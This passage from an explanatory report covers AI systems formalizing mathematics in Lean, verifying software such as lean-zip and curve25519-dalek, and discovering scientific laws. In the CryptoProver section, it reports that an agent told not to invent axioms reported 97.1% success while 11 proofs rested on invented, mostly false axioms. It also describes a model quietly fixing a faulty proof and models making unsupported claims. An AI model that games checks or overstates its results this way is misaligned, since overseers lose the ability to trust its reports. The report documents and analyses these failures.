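Feng and colleagues then turned the finished library into a test for 17 models. Given one textbook item and the Lean code it depends on, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, produced an accepted translation 20.3% of the time. This probably understates their ability, because a translation is accepted only if a program can show that it is equivalent to the reference, and the program misses some equivalences. None of the 17 is among the strongest models of late 2026.

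### The Riemann hypothesis

The longest proofs of 2026 show why the source of the definitions matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a known series of trivial ones, has real part 1/2. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end, and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

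People had written the formal statement before the proof existed. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions human experts review. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The project also used closely related functions to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers. This had already tested the definitions, because a serious mistake in them would probably have made that proof fail.

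Other mathematicians could therefore check the result in a day without reading the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they put the statement into a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland also checked whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be proved from its formal version. This tests a definition well, because a misformalized hypothesis would be unlikely to imply all of these equivalents.

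Alpöge's library must contain many definitions and intermediate results of its own. These don't have to match anything in the mathematical literature for the hypothesis to be true. At worst, an oddly defined concept fails to help prove the final statement. The people who certified the proof had to trust only that statement and the definitions it depends on, all of which came from Mathlib.

### When the paper and the Lean code differ

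Someone who wants to learn from a proof, or to build on one of its intermediate results, needs the written and formal versions to match throughout. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI released the proof as a written paper with a Lean version. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and it follows a different calculation.

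The mismatch doesn't threaten the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct, although many readers would assume it does.

A smaller example suggests how such differences arise. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Producing a proof that compiles is a reasonable goal, and the result would satisfy anyone who only wanted the theorem, but it would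 mislead anyone checking whether the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, we can't infer from this how often things go wrong in practice.

Sometimes the Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports on Xena that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of the papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

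### Libraries of definitions written by AI

Checking a statement is quick when its concepts are already in Mathlib. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to translate economics research into Lean, relies on this and says that a person who reads Lean can check the statements and definitions reasonably quickly while the machine handles the proofs. But Mathlib still lacks many of the concepts that modern research needs. Buzzard gives the example of a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which needs more than 10,000 lines of new code.

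Axiom Math ran into this gap when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem lists every such group, but Mathlib lacks most of the 26 exceptional ones, called the sporadic groups. The company's statement takes the missing definitions from Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write and review the code while people write the plans and the reviewing rules. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard wrote in November 2026 that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

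Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the true one would be missing from the list, and the classification would be false and so impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that weaken the theorem. A definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove.

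Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project is larger still. Mathematicians have been writing this open reference work on algebraic geometry since 2005, and it now has about 7,654 pages. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company's agents turned it into about 16 million lines of Lean. The staff imposed a loose hierarchy, and the agents found many of their own tasks. An in-house Lean expert first taught the agents what good work looks like, and Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they later learned to recognize it on their own. Mehta names nobody who compared the Lean definitions with the original text.

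This project is about as long as the Riemann hypothesis project, but the risk is different. Axiom wants other people and AI systems to build on its library, so somebody may rely on any definition in it. The proofs of later theorems test these definitions to some extent because they use them. But as the logic textbook shows, an error may surface long after an agent has made it, and other agents may work around it instead of correcting it.

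Even long projects can include careful checking. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. The project team and one of the mathematicians behind the original paper then audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic concepts. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), a project on algebraic structures, people chose the definitions and agents wrote the code. Several AI models reviewed every chapter and main result, and the team corrected or narrowed overstated claims.

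| Project | Who wrote the formal statements and definitions? | Who compared them with the intended mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | People, in Mathlib | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Quantum complexity result | AI agents, following a paper by people | An author of that paper and the project team |
| Vertex operator algebras | AI agents, using definitions that people chose | AI reviewers, under human direction |
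| Finite simple groups | AI systems, in Tau Ceti | Nobody Buzzard had met, for the sporadic groups |
| Stacks Project | AI agents, following a text by people | Not reported |

The table suggests that human checking depends more on the amount of material than on the difficulty of the mathematics. Experts checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it was a single statement they had cared about for years. A library of thousands of definitions needs either far more expert time or AI reviewers that people have good reason to trust. The AnnalsChallenge audits are the best evidence so far that AI reviewers can find what experts miss, but the audits cover only 50 statements, built on definitions from a human-maintained library.

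### New conjectures and definitions

In all these projects, people had already decided what was worth stating. There is much less evidence on whether AI systems can propose good conjectures or definitions. Axiom Math lists a dozen papers from August to October 2026, half of which fully or partly prove conjectures that other mathematicians had posed.

The clearest exception concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. Axiom's system was asked to formalize and improve this theorem, and it developed a sharper one by itself, with an explicit lower bound on the proportion and an explicit point beyond which it applies. No person had stated this result first. But Mazur's theorem supplied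 its form, and "improve" had a clear meaning, since a theorem with explicit numbers is stronger than one without them.

Formalization can also show that a published statement is false. While translating a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion in the argument. Other proofs of the theorem remained valid, and the company's mathematicians developed a new one. Axiom credits people with both finding the error and fixing it.

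Choosing a definition is harder to score than sharpening a bound. Browning and colleagues found that some papers don't make clear which of several standard definitions they use. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may have to be smooth, or it may only have to satisfy the equation in a weaker sense. Either choice gives a legitimate theorem that the proof checker accepts. In such cases, the team asked the papers' authors which definition they had meant. An AI system could have asked too, but it couldn't have settled the question with a proof.

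AI agents propose formulations, and some turn out badly. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a library about a mathematical tool from quantum physics. AI agents wrote the whole library under human supervision. The project published notes on plausible formulations that it had to reject, and on places where the formal statements depart from the literature. Such notes could show how good an AI system's first choice of definition is. No study here has compared experts and AI systems in a way that would settle who chooses better. Both would need to define the same new concept independently, and other mathematicians would need to judge the definitions by the theorems they make possible.

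## Reports from software verified with AI

Companies and researchers now use AI to verify programs that people rely on, including compression libraries and messaging software. These programs have to run on real machines and handle any input from users or attackers, unlike benchmark problems. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the projects, many of whom sell AI or verification.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

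zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with minimal guidance. The result is called lean-zip. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, and that version passed zlib's existing tests. Next came proofs of its key properties. The last step, still unfinished at the time, was a faster version with a proof that it behaves like the readable one.

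According to the main theorem, lean-zip returns the original data when it compresses and then decompresses anything smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level.

The theorem would hold even for a program that compresses nothing. If both functions returned their input unchanged, "compressing" a file and then "decompressing" it would still give back the original. The table lists other things the theorem doesn't prove.

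| Not covered by the theorem | What a program could do and still satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Size of the output | Make every file larger |
| File format | Write files that no other program can open, and fail to open theirs |
| Damaged or malicious files | Return the wrong data without a warning |
| Time and memory | Take a year over each file |
| Large inputs | Fail on anything of one gigabyte or more |

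lean-zip is a much better program than these. It passed zlib's tests, and the project includes further theorems about the components of the format. But anyone who saw only the main theorem would have to take the rest on trust.

De Moura explains that Claude chose the one-gigabyte limit, which was not a requirement, because it was large enough to complete the proof. He says a human engineer would probably have removed it. Slides from June 2026 on the Lean website give a new version of the theorem, which lets the user set a maximum output size and guarantees the result for all data up to that size.

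### What later testing found

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

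One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header listed several exabytes of data crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's archive reader.

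The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n* bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it allocates only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more data than fits. This affected every version of Lean up to that time, and the proofs couldn't reveal it because they assume the runtime works.

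Both faults therefore lay outside what had been proved. But the clean result for the verified code can't be credited to the main theorem, because the tests checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and the theorem covers only the data returned. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors in any Lean program, whatever its specification.

### Half a day for a library that Signal uses

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) present CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library of cryptographic arithmetic that the Signal messenger uses. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. They didn't verify Signal's protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and keep replacing them. Inc. Russia nevertheless reported in autumn 2026 that an AI tool had verified the protocol in half a day for less than $500,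 work that had taken three specialists five months.

People supplied the library's public contracts, which state what each function guarantees to the programs that call it. They also supplied the mathematical definitions, a set of arithmetic facts, 48 axioms, and the order in which to do the proofs. Claude Fable 5 wrote everything in between, including the internal specifications that connect the code to the public contracts.

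Like a loop invariant, an internal specification only helps to prove a requirement, so a bad one can't weaken the final result. During the run, Claude wrote a false internal specification and corrected it after a machine-checked counterexample. Its finished verification of the library was more compact than the experts', with 196 proof functions instead of 235 and fewer than half as many lines of proof. Only 88 functions appeared in both, so Claude had largely worked out its own approach. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the shorter proofs will be easier to maintain.

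This protection fails if the model can add axioms. In an earlier campaign, Sun and colleagues told the agent in its prompt not to invent any. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the library, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on invented axioms, ten of them false. One of these axioms had no precondition and in effect made any string of bytes the correct encoding of any point on the curve. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 in a fresh session for $45, so it could have done the work without inventing axioms. The ban on changing the specification held throughout the campaign because a program enforced it. In the final system, programs also enforce the ban on new axioms.

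Sun and colleagues warn against comparing 11.4 hours directly with five months. The 11.4 hours began after people had supplied the contracts and built the system, and the five months are calendar time, not hours worked. They expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it. They also did not check whether the contracts were adequate or whether the code leaks secrets through the time it takes to run. Chuyue Sun and co-author Clark Barrett are affiliated with &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification.

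### Google DeepMind's work on the Signal protocol

A separate project did verify code that implements the Signal protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers and several AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every specification. One goal is to keep messages protected before and after an attacker briefly gains access to a device. AI agents then wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks.

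According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust. The trusted text is 0.4% as long as the proofs, but a mistake in it could undermine them. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes agents writing part of this text, the first definitions of how the processor's instructions, memory and system calls behave. If one of those definitions were wrong, the proof would be about a slightly different machine from the one in a user's phone.

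The researchers also tested whether their specifications were strong enough to catch real mistakes. They put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a proof about the correct code alone, because a specification that accepted everything would have failed the test. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were known in advance.

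The project assumes that the low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts. CryptoProver, a separate project, works at roughly that level, but someone would have to check that its contracts match DeepMind's assumptions before combining the two results. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* adds that DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities, benefited from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work, and has not disclosed the cost. It also reports that DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri says AI should not write both the goals and the proofs, comparing this to taking an exam you set yourself.

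The team verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt divides the work similarly. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that agents write the proofs on their own but only help formalize the cryptographic standards, and that experts still need to design and review the formalization. All three teams kept people in charge of the outermost specification as a safeguard. None tested what an AI system would have written alone, so their choice doesn't show that its specifications would have been worse.

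### When the specification already exists

Some projects need little human judgement about what to specify, because the specification can be based on existing material. De Moura recommends using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification of a fast one, as in the last step of lean-zip. Theorem, a company that sells AI verification, applied the same principle to translation in *lf-lean*, where models translated 1,276 statements from Rocq into Lean. Each specification required the translation to be equivalent to the original, and a program generated these specifications automatically. Models produced verified translations of 97% of the statements. Engineers did six very hard ones by hand, and the models then completed the rest. Nobody had to define correctness for each statement, but any error in an original statement is also in its translation.

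Anthropic and Theorem worked together on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that 239 entry points (places where other software can call a library) will not crash under stated conditions. The proofs are about compiled machine code, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Attempting the proofs exposed bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing is unlikely to reach.

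Almost every program shares the requirement "does not crash", so a model can supply it without knowing what the program is for. It is also a weak requirement, since an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would meet it. Anthropic acknowledges that the guarantees also assume a simulated Linux system running one thread at a time. Both companies have a commercial interest in these results, though the makers of the libraries can check the bugs themselves.

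### Bugs found by formalizing code

Most accounts from autumn 2026 concern bugs rather than complete proofs. In September, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said that Claude Opus 5.5 had needed only a couple of short prompts to formalize another Anthropic product in Lean and sometimes TLA+. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs are real. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification by experts, so they have a commercial reason to stress what AI can't yet do alone. Anthropic likewise has a reason to publicise what AI can do.

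In October Harmonic extended Aristotle from mathematics to C programs and chip designs. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that researchers had recently used the technology to find critical bugs in the programming language PHP, which led to a rush to patch them. The report accompanied Harmonic's own announcement.

Similar accounts appeared earlier in the year. Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) describes a system from GitHub, which sells AI coding tools. With almost no human involvement, AI chooses what to specify, writes the specifications and proves the theorems. Across three existing codebases, the system produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, reported in May that leading models often missed bugs when they reviewed its C++ code but found them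 when asked to prove the code correct (Backlist, *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client*, 2026).

Proving can have this effect because the model can't finish a proof until every case is handled, including unusual inputs that a reviewer might miss.

### Warnings about false confidence

According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the formal verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who automate specifications with AI may get a false sense of security. The article gives the warning in one sentence, without an example, but other practitioners describe how this could happen.

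Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several servers. The program uses its own version of a published method called Raft, but Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another case, a model specified that a server keeps every vote it receives, while the real program replaces old votes with new ones. A proof about either specification could be valid and still not apply to the real program.

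Models may also choose properties that are easy to state. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), a consultant describes how they and a client tried to get a good liveness property from Claude but got only obvious invariants. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that every request gets a reply. A server that never replies would satisfy a specification that only forbids wrong replies. The consultant published the post in March and acknowledged that it might be out of date by June.

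Software can be formally proved and still have serious defects. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that a supervised agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software and that a verifier proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, but verification still missed several critical defects. Specifications written by experts can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the developers of the verified cryptographic library libcrux, reported a rounding mistake in one of the library's formal specifications.

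FlashProve is an Anthropic prototype that proves which AI model produced a given reply. It exists as a paper, as Lean statements and as running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out whether they do.

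The reply to these warnings is that formalizing even an imperfect model of a program exposes real bugs. This is right, because anyone can confirm a suspected bug by running the actual program, so an inaccurate model at worst produces a false alarm. A proof that no bugs exist has no such safeguard, since an error in the model can hide a bug. Andronick and Klein's warning therefore applies to claims that software is correct, and much less to bug-finding. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which is an easy way to catch some mismatches between the two.

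### Missing failures and missing comparisons

We can't learn from case reports how often AI succeeds at such work. A company that tries to verify its software with AI and gives up has little reason to announce it, so the published accounts might look much the same even if only one project in five succeeded. Sun and colleagues are unusual in publishing their failed campaign, but they say they chose both libraries partly because the libraries suited the experiment.

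The time savings are also mostly estimates. The Lean slides report that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified part of a programming language with Claude's help in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Theorem estimates the human effort for its translations at more than two and a half person-years. No second team did the same work without AI, so these estimates are untested, though they may be about right.

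The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a test Anthropic published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in four software projects. Each bug breaks one of the program's invariants. The model had to infer the invariant from the code in one condition, and the researchers supplied it in the other.

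| Method | Bugs found when the model inferred the invariant | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Writing informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

When the model was given the invariant, it found nearly every violation, so working out the invariant seems to have been the harder part. Naming the broken invariant also shows where to look, which may explain some of the gain. The table doesn't support the idea that proving works better than reviewing when the model has to find the invariant itself, although these proofs were informal and Category Labs had asked for formal ones.

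A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without being given the invariants. Memory may have helped, because recent Claude models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised. Nobody gave the same code to human experts, so we don't know how many of the invariants they would have worked out.

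## Laws of nature and behaviour: finding the right equation

Like a specification, a scientific law is a short statement that excludes most of what could conceivably happen and leaves out detail that doesn't matter for its purpose. But if a planet departs from a law of motion, the law is wrong, whereas we normally blame the program when it breaks its specification. Measurements can therefore refute a law, but only people can say that a specification is not what they wanted.

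Measurements alone don't pick out a single law, however. Suppose *y* equals *x* at the points 1, 2 and 3. The formula *y* = *x* fits, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). At *x* = 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. A measurement there would rule out at least one of them, but infinitely many other formulas would fit all four points. Scientists therefore also judge a formula by its simplicity, its agreement with known constraints and what else it explains.

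### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, genetic programming, which represents each formula as a tree of operations, variables and numbers. The program keeps the formulas that fit best, changes and recombines their parts at random, and repeats. The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with length that the search becomes very slow, and most such programs make no use of the science behind the data. A language model can start from formulas that make sense for the subject, such as a chemical reaction, and revise them based on how well they fit.

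AI Feynman, a program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, used ideas from physics to narrow the search. It trained a neural network on the data, then used the network to look for simplifications, such as a force that depends only on the distance between two positions. It recovered all 100 equations that its designers had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71.

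Those equations became a standard test, but they also appear in the textbooks that language models are trained on. Shojaee and colleagues found that a small model's error on them drops suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that the model has memorised them.

### Finding what stays the same

A conserved quantity is an invariant of a physical system, such as the total energy of a frictionless pendulum. AI Poincaré, which Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark published in 2021, uses recordings of a system's motion to estimate how many conserved quantities it has.

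The state of a weight on a frictionless spring has two variables, its position *x* and its velocity *v*. In suitable units, *x*² + *v*² never changes, so the state moves around a circle. The circle has one dimension, one fewer than the number of variables, and that difference corresponds to one conserved quantity. AI Poincaré counts conserved quantities by measuring the dimension of the region that a trajectory covers and subtracting it from the number of variables. Its designers tested it on five systems, including three bodies attracting each other by gravity.

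Knowing how many quantities a system conserves doesn't give a formula for any of them, and the formula is never unique. If *x*² + *v*² stays constant, so do its square and its logarithm. No recording of the spring can show which of these to call energy. Physicists prefer the first because the energies of separate systems then add up.

### Laws that no textbook contains

To test discovery rather than recall, researchers ask a model to find a law it can't have seen in training. In 111 problems, Shojaee and colleagues rearrange a familiar equation, so that a model might have to find the distance between two masses from the force instead of the force from the distance. In another 128, they add an invented but plausible term to known ones. The best methods solved 31.5% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. The language models were GPT-4o-mini and two others of similar or lower ability, so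 these scores are long out of date.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters the operations and exponents in 12 known laws to make 108 new ones. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses its own experiments to find the law. In the easiest setting, it picks two masses and a distance and gets back the force. In harder ones, the law is part of a larger system, such as an orbit, and the model has to work it out from the motion, using other equations it is given. An answer counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

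GPT-5 found the right form in 72.9% of the 324 tasks, but in only 29.9% of those that put the most heavily altered laws inside the most complex systems. Even random noise at a level of 0.0001 lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13% to 15%. Stronger models did slightly worse when they could run code. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models used code to refine a formula that already fitted fairly well, and stopped looking for a different one.

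The newest results on these tasks are in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers tested smaller models with and without EpiCompass, a tool that records which observations support or contradict each hypothesis.

| Model | All tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 72.9% | 29.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 12.5% |
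| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 72.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 53.0% | 17.6% |

So a small model from late 2026 can nearly match the best overall score from a year earlier. The strongest current models would probably score higher, but Yu and colleagues didn't include them. They also looked at why a third small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, went wrong. In 25% of its runs it made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16% it identified contrary evidence but kept its hypothesis. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 20% and 10%.

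NewtonBench gives the model the variables that the law involves, but *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to identify them. It has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, some with invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model releases test particles, observes how they move, and submits a program that predicts their motion and a written explanation. To pass, the program must predict accurately and the explanation must score at least 90% on a scoring guide written by experts.

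The strongest models of spring 2026 passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that with EpiCompass, Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error in these worlds fell to a tenth of its previous value, but its explanation score slipped from 0.54 to 0.51.

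### Competing with published formulas

Unlike simulated worlds, where the answer is known, real data may contain patterns that nobody has described yet. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each with real data and published formulas. A model has to propose a formula, which the researchers test on data the model hasn't seen. A formula whose error equals that of the best published one typically scores 50, one with half that error scores 75, and a perfect one scores 100.

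GPT-6 averaged 51.3, GPT-5.5 50.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 48.9, so the best models are about level with the experts. Remembering the experts' formulas doesn't explain this, because GPT-6 clearly beat the published formula 59% of the time on the 46 problems where none of 14 models could reproduce it from memory.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Huang and colleagues helped the models by giving priority to topics where the published formulas left room for improvement, but helped the experts by using the best-performing published formula on each problem as the standard. A published formula may also have had to do more than fit this particular data.

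For that reason, Huang and colleagues also scored each formula against scientific constraints from the literature. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a peak implying a resonance that does not exist. Overall, when two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

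The second half of the study uses the same problems but hides an altered version of a published formula in a simulator. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered formula in 42% of cases, the most of any model. One problem altered the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance. All 14 models found the published part of the formula, but none found the complete altered version.

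Models also had trouble recognising their best work. Huang and colleagues scored the formulas each model tried before submitting its answer. GPT-5.4-mini had often tried a better formula than the one it submitted, and the gap averaged 14 points on the 100-point scale. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 3 to 4 points. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own finished answers. In 60% of cases, it rejected an answer that was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity and better on one of them.

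People can use new measurements to choose between candidate equations, as they use a proof checker to choose between loop invariants, but measurements take time and money and test only how well an equation fits the data.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's later laws explained those shapes and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether an AI model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

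Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model then predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the same model further, this time to predict the force on each planet, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They repeated the analysis on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

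Three of the five formulas leave out distance, which anyone could calculate from the positions. One could object that the orbits contain little information about the planet's own mass, a factor in the force, because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on it. But this wouldn't explain why the formulas leave out distance.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models to predict legal moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the models had kept only the information about the board that they needed to predict legal moves.

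Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the right description. This transformer was small and was given only coordinates, whereas the language models in NewtonBench can design experiments and write down a law, often the right one. The test for both is whether the description still works on a different question.

### Models of how people and animals choose

Psychologists and neuroscientists write equations for behaviour too. In a common experiment, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of a reward change over time. Experts often assume that the learner keeps an estimate of each option's value and, after each choice, moves the chosen option's estimate part of the way towards the reward received. If the estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learner moves a fifth of the way, the new estimate is 0.6. A second equation turns the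 estimates into a probability of choosing each option.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes how researchers traditionally write a few such models by hand and fit each one to the data. AI can try many more models. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write short programs to predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies, then keep the best programs and revise them over many rounds. For each species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models experts had developed over years of work on this kind of task.

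People had chosen the experiment, the inputs (past choices and rewards) and the score, which was how well a program predicted behaviour. Within those limits, AI did better than the specialists. But a program that predicts choices may still describe the wrong mental process, much as the tea-drinking customer's behaviour doesn't establish what the customer wants.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, November 2026) tries to deal with this. Its method, DisCo, adds one step to the search that rejects models with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters. For example, a model might have one parameter for how much a person enjoys rewards and another for how strongly enjoyment affects choice, but use only their product. Values of 2 and 3 then predict the same behaviour as 1 and 6, so the data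 can't determine either parameter.

On three tasks, DisCo's models performed about as well as models that researchers had designed for each task. Without the structural check, the search rewarded only prediction. It tended to produce models that broke known constraints on behaviour, and those models were less consistently related to other measures of people's thinking.

AI can also model people's mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which people infer a rule from coloured grids. The researchers gave a language model a program that solves a puzzle correctly and a wrong answer from a person, then had it edit the program until it produced that answer. They collected 93,855 such programs for human answers to 723 puzzles, far more than anyone could write by hand. Each program is a guess at what the person misunderstood,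 and different misunderstandings may lead to the same wrong answer.

### A formula for gluon scattering

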